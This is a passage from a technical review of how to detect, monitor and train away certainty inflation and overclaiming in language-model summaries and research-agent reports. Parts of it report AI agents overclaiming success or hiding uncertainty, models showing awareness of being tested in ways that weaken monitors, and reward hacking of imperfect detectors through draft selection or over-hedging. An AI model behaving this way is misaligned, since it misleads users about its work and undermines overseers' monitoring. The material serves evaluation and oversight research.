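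The judge's instructions are inconsistent, which could affect the scores of claims that are broader than their evidence. Suppose a report says that drug X helps older people, but every trial it cites included only men. The table gives this claim a 3 because its scope has to change. But under a later instruction in the prompt, the judge must weigh the evidence for and against the conclusion, and the repair labels are "not the test". That could justify a 1, because no document contradicts the claim as it applies to women, or a 5, because no document establishes it for them.

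The method also requires many model calls. For each pair of a conclusion and a document, it runs two searches and generates a list of aspects. A typical Gemini Deep Research report, with about seven conclusions and 39 cited documents, would take roughly 800 calls before judging starts.

### Results for seven research agents

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 research questions from four benchmarks. They count a score of 3 or more as material smoothing. The ranges below cover all four benchmarks, and the last two columns are for the largest, ResearcherBench.

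| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 | Documents per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 3% | 9 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 4% | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 6% | 22 |
| QUEST (open model) | 55–73% | 12% | 10 |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 59–68% | 7% | 17 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 35% | 39 |

Gemini's rate is about three times that of the two GPT 5.6 agents. The number of documents cited is probably not the main reason, though it might explain part of the gap, because the skeptical search checks every cited document and so has more chances to find an objection in a report with more citations. Systems that cited more documents did tend to have higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.37), but among reports by the same system the correlation was only 0.03.

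Three patterns recurred across systems. One is "unsupported composition", in which the agent combines findings from separate sources into a conclusion that none of the sources tested. For example, one report named three techniques that each make a model more efficient in some settings, and concluded that using them together "ensures" that very large models stay fast. None of the cited documents included a test of the combination. A detector that checks each part against its own source would miss this error, so this pattern is the best argument for checking the report as a whole.

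The other two patterns also occur in single sentences. "Scope expansion" turns a result from one setup into a general rule, much like the overgeneralized summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee studied. "Premature closure" describes a partial result in conclusive language. In one report, for example, a training method "fundamentally resolves" a problem that the evidence shows it only reduces.

Some questions seem to make the agent more likely to overstate its sources' findings. When a user asks which of two approaches is more promising, the agent may drop qualifications to justify a choice. When a user asks for an overview of a topic, it may generalize from one finding to the whole field.

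### How reliable the scores are

Two authors scored 73 claims with the judge's rubric, without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score to 58% of the claims and differed by at most one point on 96%. The judge agreed with the first annotator almost as often, with 56% and 93%. The paper gives two different sets of alphas for agreement with the first annotator, but the judge's alpha is close to the second annotator's in both (0.62 and 0.64 in one set, 0.68 and 0.71 in the other).

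When the judge scored a claim 3 or more, the first annotator did too 62% of the time. By that annotator's standard, more than a third of the flagged claims were false alarms. The two annotators sometimes disagreed about which claims deserved a 3 or more (a kappa of 0.62), so some of those cases are debatable. The annotators also designed the study, and people who didn't might agree less.

On the same 73 claims, the judge, GPT-5, scored the systems further apart than the first annotator did. The annotator's average score was 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini, a gap of 0.75. GPT-5's averages were 1.71 and 3.04, a gap of 1.33. GPT-5 was more lenient than the annotator towards Luna, another OpenAI model, and harsher towards the two other systems in the sample. This could be a bias towards its own model family or a tendency to use more of the scale.

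Two judges from other companies, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked the three systems in the same order as GPT-5 but gave much higher scores overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Luna an average of 2.88, close to what GPT-5 gave Gemini. The ranking is therefore more credible than rates such as "29% of Luna's claims are materially smoothed", which depend heavily on the choice of judge.

This validation covers only the final score. To test the evidence, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their reports using the quotations SmoothScore had collected. On a rubric written by experts, Luna's reports gained 4.4 points and Sonnet 5's gained 12.0, compared with 4.1 and 9.7 when the models received the full documents. The quotations are useful, but the rubric measures a report's overall quality, so the gains don't show whether the searches missed an important qualification.

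### Reading the documents reduces smoothing

Agents often don't open the pages they cite. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and relied on search snippets for the rest, with a median length of 585 characters. Sonnet 5 fetched the full text of only 2%, though its search tool may have shown it more of each page than the researchers could observe. An agent that reads only snippets can easily miss qualifications deep in a document.

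Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether reading more would help by having both models rewrite their reports with the full text of the cited documents in the prompt and web search turned off. They also tried adding instructions to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements and avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion. The table shows the share of claims scoring 3 or more.

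| Condition | GPT 5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

For both models, the combined reduction is larger than the sum of the two separate reductions. This makes sense because a model can't report a condition it hasn't read, and it may leave out one it has read.

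The instructions describe nearly the same faults that the judge checks for, so a low score could also come from excessive caution. SmoothScore penalizes conclusions that are too strong but not ones that are too weak, so a report that called all evidence mixed would score very well. In the printed examples, the rewrites keep most conclusions and add their conditions, but the researchers picked those examples by hand. Having people compare the rewritten reports with the evidence would show whether the rewrites downplay it.

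### Counting documents for and against

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, take a simpler approach. Their system splits the output into short claims and labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each one. It then calculates two scores, and lower is better for both:

- The count score is the share of claims with at least one supporting and at least one contradicting document.
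- The ratio score is the average over all claims of contradicting / (supporting + contradicting).

If nine trials find that drug X reduces fractures and one finds that it doesn't, the claim that drug X reduces fractures counts as a conflict with a ratio of 0.1.

The labelling step works well. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it detected conflicts with an F1 of 0.94 on 2,293 test items. More than half of the items come from datasets in which researchers planted false information, and these conflicts may be easier to spot than those between real studies. On web pages about contentious questions, the F1 was just as high, but the system wrongly reported a conflict for 16% of the claims without one.

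However, the system can miss exaggeration because it looks for conflict and counts partial support as support. If every trial included only men, each would partly support the claim that drug X helps older people, and both scores would be a perfect zero. The system also gives every document equal weight, so one unreliable website can make a well-established claim look disputed.

Splitting the output can even penalize honest reporting. Liu and colleagues had models write reports from conflicting documents on 100 topics. Telling GPT-5.4 mini to hedge and acknowledge disagreement lowered its count score only from 51% to 50%, and detailed instructions raised Qwen3-32B's from 54% to 56%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the detailed instructions led models to write sentences like "A reports X; B reports Y". The extractor splits such a sentence into two claims, each contradicted by a document, although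 the whole sentence is balanced. SmoothScore keeps the halves together, which may be one reason it showed a larger effect from similar instructions.

### Explicit rules can be too cautious

Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026), in *CalBrief*, tested whether fixed rules could decide how strongly a group of papers supports a conclusion. They collected 16 groups of AI papers and 96 conclusions, and human reviewers labelled 61 of the conclusions as having moderate support and 35 as having weak support. CalBrief first has a language model identify each paper's role and any gaps in the evidence. A fixed set of rules then chooses one of four labels:

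- "Insufficient evidence" if no paper supports the conclusion.
- "Uncertain" if there is a gap related to its scope, such as missing external validation, or an unresolved mismatch between a benchmark and the ability it should measure.
- "Moderate" if papers with complementary roles support it and no serious gap remains.
- "Weak" otherwise.

The rules had a macro-F1 of 0.04, compared with 0.39 for always answering "moderate" and 0.44 to 0.63 for language models that chose between the two labels directly. CalBrief gave 59 of the 61 moderate conclusions a lower label.

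The comparison is too harsh because the human labels include only "moderate" and "weak", so any answer of "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence" is automatically wrong. When Fu and colleagues gave three other models the same four options without the rules, the models' scores also fell sharply, and that drop accounts for about 63% of the gap between direct prompting and CalBrief. Giving the models information about gaps and scope made almost no difference, and CalBrief's pipeline accounts for the remaining 36%.

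Counting "uncertain" as "moderate" and "insufficient evidence" as "weak" raises CalBrief's macro-F1 to 0.53, which is within the range for direct prompting. But even with this generous conversion, CalBrief labels 43 of the 61 moderate conclusions too low, so it is still too cautious.

CalBrief's rules treat a limited claim as if it were a poorly supported one. "In 200 men over 65, drug X was associated with fewer falls" needs no evidence about women, because it doesn't mention them. The human reviewers judged claims this way, but CalBrief lowered the label whenever broader evidence was missing. An exaggeration detector with the same flaw would wrongly flag the most careful outputs. SmoothScore also organizes the evidence first, but it leaves the final decision to a judge that reads the claim's wording, which seems the better design.

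### Evidence the report never cites

A report can match its cited documents and still mislead readers if its author searched for evidence on only one side. SmoothScore and ConflictScore can't detect this because they check only the documents they are given. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) proposes estimating which side the evidence supports across all the documents an agent could have selected, correcting for how likely the agent was to select each one. This requires a log of the agent's search decisions, but some agents, such as Gemini Deep Research, don't show their browsing steps.

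Another option is to compare the report with an independent review of the same question. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) does this with systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. In that comparison, 55% of the conclusions written by OpenAI's o3-deep-research contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. This approach works only for questions that someone has already reviewed carefully, and a contradiction may mean that the agent used a newer trial and the review is out of date.

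### Which part of a paper is the source?

A paper can also claim its main result more strongly in one section than in another. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) gave GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, the full text of articles from eight journals. The model identified each article's main result and rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly the abstract, discussion and conclusion each claimed it. Between 193 and 2,955 articles per journal had ratings for all three sections.

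In six of the eight journals, in fields from agronomy to healthcare and electronics, the discussion had the lowest average rating and either the abstract or the conclusion had the highest. In the other two, the humanities and social science journals, the sections differed little.

No human checked the ratings, so the results can't show whether people would also find the abstracts stronger. Thelwall argues that a human check is unnecessary because the study is about how a language model reads papers, which is reasonable for that limited aim. The model rated all three sections in a single answer, so it may have relied on a general expectation that discussions are cautious. Discussions also tend to contain a study's limitations, which might have lowered the model's rating even where the authors stated the main result just as firmly. All eight journals belong to one publisher, MDPI.

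If the pattern is real, a summary can be faithful to the abstract and still overstate the paper. Suppose the abstract says that drug X "reduces" fractures, but the discussion says it "may reduce" them. If a model receives only the abstract and writes "reduces", it hasn't exaggerated its source, but its summary makes a stronger claim than the full paper does. The benchmark of press releases can't detect this kind of overstatement, since it compares each release with a sentence from the abstract.

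Choosing which source text to check a report against is even harder when a research agent wrote the report. SmoothScore compares the report with the full text of its cited documents, although the agent may have read only a snippet of each. That is the right comparison for a reader who trusts the citations, but it doesn't distinguish between overstating what the agent read and not reading enough.

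Running the same detector against more than one text, such as a paper's abstract and its discussion, would show where a claim was strengthened. If the output matches the abstract but is stronger than the discussion, the stronger claim was already in the paper. The model strengthened the claim if its output is stronger than both.

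## Using the scores to monitor models

How accurate a detector has to be depends on what its scores are for. For comparing two models, it can overcount inflation as long as it overcounts equally for both. For tracking one model over several months, a constant bias is tolerable, but a detector that changes during that time is not. Flagging single outputs for a person to check requires much more accuracy, because every false alarm takes up the reviewer's time and the errors can't average out.

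### How often models shift certainty

Belem and colleagues report the most detailed figures for comparing models. They had five models paraphrase 397 scientific findings and rewrite them as news for *The New York Times*. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports and simplified them for patients. The pairwise judge, which tracks average human opinion better than a typical single reader does, compared each output with its source. The table gives the percentage of outputs that shifted in either direction. The last column gives the ratio of inflated to deflated outputs, first for science and then for X-rays.

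| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Inflation ÷ deflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 / 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 / 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 / 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 / 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 / 0.6 |

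The rates range from 12.5% to 75% and depend about as much on the task as on the model. In news rewrites, Claude and Gemini often opened with phrases like "Researchers have discovered", while gpt-5.4-nano tended to keep the source's "We find". Inflation was usually 1.5 to 2 times as common as deflation, except with gpt-5.4-nano and Llama. Both were roughly balanced on science. On X-rays, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it, while gpt-5.4-nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it.

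These percentages are more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often a reader would notice a change. When Belem and colleagues repeated the measurement with the retrained certainty classifier, the news rates fell to between 29% and 42%, but only Claude and Llama, half a point apart, changed places in the ranking. The classifier and the judge agree less on the direction of the changes. By the classifier's scores, Llama raised the certainty of 11.8% of its X-ray paraphrases and lowered that of 1.2%, so Llama looks like an exception there only in the judge's scores.

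The judge also reports some shifts where there are none. In the controlled test with edited sentences, it labelled 13 of the 100 unchanged pairs as shifted, nine up and four down. A perfectly faithful model could therefore have a rate of about 13%, slightly above gpt-5.4-nano's lowest figure. This baseline could be higher or lower for the X-ray sentences, because they are a different kind of text and the final judge uses a different prompt. A rate of 75% is still clearly above it, but 12.5% might not be.

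Belem and colleagues ran the same judge on the news sentences that journalists had written about these findings, and it found a shift in certainty in 23.9% of them. The models' rate was two or three times as high, but this isn't a controlled comparison. The journalists weren't asked to rewrite a single sentence, and they had other information and their own editorial aims. The sample also includes only findings whose news version people had rated as a close match, so journalists' freer rewrites would have been excluded, while every model rewrite counted.

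### Size, repetition and whole documents

Belem and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently better at preserving certainty. The totals support this, but they don't show the difference between outputs that raised certainty and outputs that lowered it. The table lists the two separately for the news results, with each family's smallest model first.

| Model | Raised (%) | Lowered (%) |
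|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 15.1 | 24.4 |
| gpt-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 |

The total for the GPT family hardly changes (44.3% for the smallest model, 46.1% for the largest), but the largest model inflates less and deflates more. In the Claude family, inflation falls by more than a third and deflation stays about the same. Except for Gemini, these results are fairly encouraging for someone worried mainly about overclaiming. With 397 sentences, each rate has a margin of error of up to 5 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

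The X-ray paraphrases show no such trend. In both the GPT and Claude families, the middle model inflated least, and the two Gemini models were within a percentage point of each other. The lowest rate was 9.8%, for gpt-5.4-mini, which is close to the judge's 9% false-alarm rate for increases, so this model may hardly have inflated anything. All these models are several releases behind the best current ones.

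Small shifts can add up when a model rewrites its own output. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence five times in a row and compared every version with the original. Most of the change in scientific findings came in the first step, but in X-ray reports the share of sentences with inflated certainty kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and then "are present".

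Judge mistakes that become more common as the wording drifts probably don't fully explain this, because random mistakes should have increased deflation too, and it stayed nearly flat. X-ray reports contain about three times as many hedges per word as the scientific findings, so they may just have more hedges to lose. When one model summarizes another's summary, a monitor that compares only neighbouring steps could find each change too small to flag, so it should also compare the final text with the first.

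The evidence on whole documents is weaker. Belem and colleagues had the models paraphrase or summarize 500 academic abstracts, and paraphrase or simplify the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge first matched the claims in the two texts and then compared their certainty:

| Documents | Claims or sentences that shifted | Inflation ÷ deflation |
|---|---|---|
| Academic abstracts | 15% to 25% | 3.1 to 11.3 |
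| X-ray reports | 2% to 5% | 0.9 to 4.6 |

No one has compared this version of the judge with independent human ratings. Belem and colleagues tried the X-ray version on 160 specially written pairs, but they also used those pairs to improve the prompt, and they had no equivalent set for abstracts. A ratio of 11 to 1 could come from the models, the judge or both. The low rates for X-ray reports are partly due to the sample. Most sentences in a report are plain descriptions, whereas half the sentences in the single-sentence test were chosen because they sounded uncertain.

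### When the average looks fine

Belem and colleagues also tested whether better instructions help. They added three requests to the prompts for the scientific tasks, one after another: preserve the meaning, don't hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. These are the results for paraphrases, averaged over the five models:

| Prompt | Raised (%) | Lowered (%) | Total shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
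| Original | 26.7 | 23.9 | 50.6 |
| All three requests | 19.4 | 20.7 | 40.1 |

If a monitor counted each increase in certainty as +1 and each decrease as −1, its average would go from +0.03 to −0.01 even though two in five paraphrases still shifted. A developer might wrongly conclude that the model now preserves certainty. Similarly, in news rewrites, the request to preserve certainty brought inflation and deflation close to balance, but their total was still 41.9%, down from 64.3%.

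The judge probably flagged some of the remaining shifts by mistake, but 40% is far above the 13% of unchanged pairs in which it flagged a shift. The guarded prompt that Du and colleagues used on hospital records also fixed only part of the problem. Understating a diagnosis in one patient's summary does not make up for overstating one in another's, so a monitor should report increases and decreases separately, not just the difference between them.

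### From rates to single flags

A judge that is good enough to estimate rates can still produce mostly false alarms. In the controlled test, the judge caught 91% of increases and wrongly flagged 9% of unchanged pairs as increases. It never mistook a decrease for an increase. If i is the share of outputs that are inflated and u is the share that are unchanged, the share of flags that are right is

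0.91i / (0.91i + 0.09u)

Here is what that means for 1,000 outputs from each of two models:

| | Model that often inflates | Model that rarely inflates |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated outputs | 250 | 50 |
| Deflated outputs | 150 | 0 |
| Unchanged outputs | 600 | 950 |
| Correct flags | 228 | 46 |
| False alarms | 54 | 86 |
| Share of flags that are right | 81% | 35% |

The judge is the same in both columns. As a model improves, a larger share of the flags will be wrong, and reviewers may start to ignore them. For 90% of the flags to be right with the second model, the judge could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of unchanged outputs.

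The 9% comes from only 100 pairs, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 16%. Across that range, the share of the second model's flags that are correct would fall from about half to about a quarter. The figures in both columns are probably too optimistic, because a real paraphrase changes vocabulary, word order and length all at once, which makes it harder to judge than the edited sentences.

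No one has published the judge's error rates for its "clearly more certain" verdicts alone. In news rewriting, four of the five models still had 1.4 to 1.8 times as many clear increases in certainty as clear decreases, so the stricter threshold doesn't remove the overall bias towards inflation.

### What AI companies monitor

In September 2026, two large developers published monitoring results that include a related kind of overstatement, in which a model exaggerates what it has done or how sure it is. They check the model's claims against the record of its actions and reasoning instead of a source document.

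OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 past coding tasks from the company's staff. OpenAI kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, had both models write a new last turn with simulated tools, and ran the same monitor on the results. The monitor raised low-severity flags on 19.46% of tasks for Sol and 13.62% for Astra. Low-severity behavior includes overstating confidence and overclaiming success, and flags for concealed uncertainty were among those that fell. Both percentages also cover other kinds of misbehavior, so they don't measure overstatement alone.

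Using the same tasks and monitor for both models is a good design, but the drop may still exaggerate the improvement. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed the cases where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, but OpenAI doesn't report the same check for low-severity flags.

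Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 comes closer to tracking models over time. A classifier flags training episodes in which a model's final report contradicts what it did. On a shared set of training environments, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model compared, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The same judge model graded every release.

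Anthropic designed this classifier to flag only clear-cut cases. That makes sense for such rare behavior, since even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than real cases. But the trend then covers only blatant contradictions. A model that stopped making false reports but began to describe partial successes too confidently would seem to have simply improved. Anthropic also runs a broader audit in which a judge scores simulated conversations on several dozen qualities, and considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

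Some of the work doesn't need a judge. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a program reads the log of an agent's actions to find which files it opened. Only the 774 runs with incomplete coverage go to a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which decides whether the agent admitted the gap, left it out or claimed more than it had done. When the researchers repeated each judgment eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Most disagreements were about whether a report was an explicit overclaim or only misleading. This consistency makes the rates stable but doesn't show that the verdicts are correct.

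### Keeping a monitor reliable

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring practice, notes that a model judge's scores are only a stand-in for what users or experts would think. It concludes that existing methods are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether those changes matter. The obvious remedy for certainty shifts is to have people label a sample of the monitored outputs. The sample should come from the same domain, since a judge tested on scientific findings could have quite different error rates on X-ray reports or legal summaries.

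*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system that does this every week. People relabel about 300 outputs, including some the judge approved and some it rejected. The judge's score must be no more than two standard deviations below the average human rater's, and a lower score triggers a revision of the judge's instructions.

This rule would be far too lenient for claim strength. In Belem and colleagues' human study, each rater's correlation with the others averaged 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Two standard deviations below the average is −0.04, so a judge that answered at random would usually pass. A monitor for certainty needs either trained labellers or many ratings per pair. It also needs a minimum standard that doesn't depend on how much the raters disagree.

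Human labels can also correct the judge's flag rate. Suppose the judge flags 28% of 10,000 outputs, and in a random sample of 300, its flag rate is 6 percentage points higher than the human rate. The corrected estimate is 22%. If the judge and the people disagree on 8% of the sample, the margin of error is about 3 points, compared with almost 5 for the 300 human labels alone. If they disagree on 20%, the margin is 5 points, and this simple correction is no more precise than using the human labels alone.

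*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) develops this idea into a method for continuous monitoring. In a question-answering test, the method kept false alarms below a preset limit of 15%, and more accurate judges gave tighter estimates.

The judge also has to stay the same. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), which studies models as peer reviewers, notes that Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026. It recommends fixing and reporting the judge's version, and checking any score threshold against current human decisions for each new version. Without these steps, if the judge is switched partway through a trend, a change in scores could come from either the model or the judge.

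A provider can update a judge without notice and without changing its name. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled examples at regular intervals. Because the texts and labels stay the same, the judge must have changed if its scores move away from the labels. The method also uses statistical tests that stay valid however often someone checks the results. With ordinary tests, a team that checked every day would eventually mistake chance variation for drift.

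A model's inflation rate can also change because its inputs change. Models inflate hedged sources more often than confident ones. If a model inflates 60% of hedged sources and 20% of confident ones, and the share of hedged sources rises from a half to three quarters, its overall inflation rate rises from 40% to 50% even though the model hasn't changed. Running each new version on a fixed set of sources avoids this problem, as does reporting separate rates for hedged and confident sources.

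The settings need to stay fixed as well. Belem and colleagues found more distortion, mostly inflation, at a temperature of 0, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer overgeneralized summaries at that setting. Lowering the temperature evidently does not always reduce overclaiming.

The judge should see each pair in both orders, with no indication of who wrote which text. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when the prompt identified Claude as their author. It also helps to report how often the two orders produce conflicting verdicts. If that share rises, the comparisons have become harder for the judge, and counting conflicts as ties could make the model look more faithful than it is.

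Length needs its own check because shortening a sentence often removes its hedges. Belem and colleagues found that shorter outputs were more likely to inflate certainty, but several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length. If a developer makes a model more concise and its inflation rate rises, comparing outputs of similar length from before and after the change would help show whether shorter outputs are the cause.

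## Using the scores to train models

A developer who can measure certainty shifts may want to train a model not to make them. This requires a better detector than monitoring does. Monitoring doesn't change the model's outputs, so some of the detector's mistakes cancel out when the scores are averaged. In training, the model learns from the scores, so it can learn the detector's mistakes too.

The gentlest method is filtering, in which the developer runs the detector over the outputs, removes the flagged ones, and trains on the rest. In the earlier example of a model that often inflates, filtering with the same judge would cut the inflated share from 25% to about 3%, but the remaining inflation would be the kind this judge misses. The deflated share would rise from 15% to 21%, because the filter removes inflated outputs but leaves the deflated ones in.

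A developer can also have the model write several drafts and keep the one with the best score. Suppose 2% of drafts contain a phrase that wrongly gets the detector's top score, much as "the document discusses" raised scores on several consistency metrics. In monitoring, this would barely affect the average. But a set of 16 drafts has a 28% chance of including the phrase, and a set of 64 has a 73% chance. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that using a flawed score to choose among more drafts helps only up to a threshold, after which the true quality of the chosen draft falls.

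Preference pairs train a model to make one output more likely than another for the same source. The model can learn any consistent difference between the preferred and rejected outputs. The controlled edits that Belem and colleagues made could serve as pairs, but a model trained to reject those that raise certainty might learn only to avoid a few adverbs, such as "definitely", and still drop "may".

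Reinforcement learning is the most demanding use of the detector. The model keeps producing new outputs, and each update makes high-scoring ones more likely, so training can reinforce outputs that the detector misjudges in ways no test set covered. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the typical sign of this, a widening gap between the training score and a stronger proxy for human judgment as training continues.

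### A reward with two penalties

A simple reward for preserving certainty could be

reward = q − a · max(0, δ) − b · max(0, −δ)

Here δ is the certainty shift from source to output, q measures how much of the source's content the output keeps, and a and b set the penalties for inflation and deflation.

Suppose the claim in the drug X source, "may reduce fracture risk", has a certainty of 0.5, and the detector's estimate of the shift is 0.2 too high half the time and 0.2 too low otherwise. The table gives the average reward for three outputs, leaving out q because all three keep the same content.

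| Output | True shift | Inflation only (a = 1, b = 0) | Equal penalties (a = b = 1) | Inflation counts double (a = 2, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "may reduce" | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| "reduces" | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| "might conceivably reduce" | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

If only inflation is penalized, the over-hedged output scores higher than the faithful one, because its extra caution makes the detector less likely to flag it by mistake. Even a perfect detector would only score the two equally. The same is true for every claim, so the safest policy is to hedge everything, including the plain statement about falls.

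Overclaiming is often the more harmful error, but penalizing inflation twice as heavily as deflation makes the over-hedged output in this example tie with the faithful one. If the penalties for inflation and deflation are a and b, a model that can adjust its wording finely minimizes its average penalty when the detector's probability of inflation is b/(a + b). That probability is a half for equal penalties, a third when inflation counts double, and zero when deflation is free. Equal penalties are therefore the natural starting point, but they work only if the detector errs equally in both directions. If it overrates the certainty of fluent prose, the model will learn to add enough hedges to cancel the bias.

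A saturated classifier creates a different problem. The drug X source states the association with falls without a hedge, so its score may already be close to the maximum. If "was clearly associated with fewer falls" scored only 0.002 higher, like the stronger wording in the liver-disease example, the penalty would be tiny compared with the 0.4 for dropping "may". Reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward between outputs, so training would do almost nothing to discourage "clearly". Some algorithms rescale the rewards within each group of drafts, but this would magnify random noise along with the 0.002 difference.

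Judges that choose from a few labels can also fail to provide a signal. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested four recent models on 198 passages, each paired with a claim it supports and a slightly stronger version. In one example, the passage says that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the stronger claim is that they were. The models rated each claim separately. When asked only about support, they failed to score the supported claim higher in 47.2% of cases. Asking explicitly about the strength of the claim reduced this to 24.5%.

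The published averages imply that only one of the 194 failures with the better prompt was a reversal. In the others, the two claims got the same score or the judge gave no usable answer. A tie harms training less than a wrong preference does, but the model learns nothing from it. Having the judges compare the two claims directly might break many of these ties.

### What reward models already teach

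Models usually reach this stage with habits from earlier training. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then train the language model to get high scores from it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model to score different ways of beginning an answer to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86.

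The human choices used to train that reward model show the same pattern, but much more weakly. Doubtful phrases appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). People may have rejected some doubtful answers because they were worse in other ways, which these counts don't control for.

A preference for plain statements could explain why models drop hedges, but not why they add boosters. Dropping hedges may be enough to make an answer sound certain. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with explicitly stated confidence.

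Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reward model and four newer ones on questions with known answers, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some of the answers. All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer contained the hedge, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

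Fein and colleagues also found a partial fix that needs no retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations separately for hedged and direct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. When they removed this direction from the activations before the model computed its score, the bias fell in all five models. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

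This makes a reward model penalize hedges less, but it doesn't teach a model to preserve them. A reward that ignored hedging would give "may reduce" and "reduces" the same score whatever the source said. The reward would still need a separate term that compares the output with its source.

Both studies used questions without a source text, so they also don't show that this bias causes exaggeration in summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters may favor confident, broadly applicable answers and that this could explain overgeneralized summaries, but they didn't test this explanation.

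### Entailment as a reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained models to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. An entailment model estimated the probability that each completed summary followed from its article, and the reward was the logarithm of that probability. A second term penalized the model for moving too far from its starting point. The table gives the results for the largest model, trained with a weak penalty.

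| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries the entailment model accepted | 63.9% | 94.7% |
| Summaries people judged fully supported | 27.3% | 56.6% |
| Summaries people judged to cover the important points | 61.6% | 78.0% |
| Average length | 21.7 words | 17.7 words |

Human ratings of support rose by 29 points, almost as much as the entailment model's acceptance rate, so the improvement was real. But the remaining errors were mostly ones the reward couldn't detect. If the 100 summaries people rated were typical, the entailment model accepted at least half of the unsupported summaries before training and at least 88% of them afterwards. More training with the same reward would therefore have corrected few of the remaining errors.

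The model's summaries improved partly because they contained less information. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries at the point in training where the entailment verdict changed. In 27 of them, the model had left out a detail, such as the suspected crime in a report of two arrests. In another case, Afghan forces who "have repelled" a Taliban advance became forces who "have been battling" the Taliban. The effect was much stronger in the smallest model, whose summaries shrank to half the length of the reference summaries.

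This reward does not penalize deflation. Human ratings of importance still improved, which suggests that many of the lost details were not very important. But a scientific summary could lose its main finding in the same way, since "drug X may affect bones" is easier to support than any specific claim about fractures.

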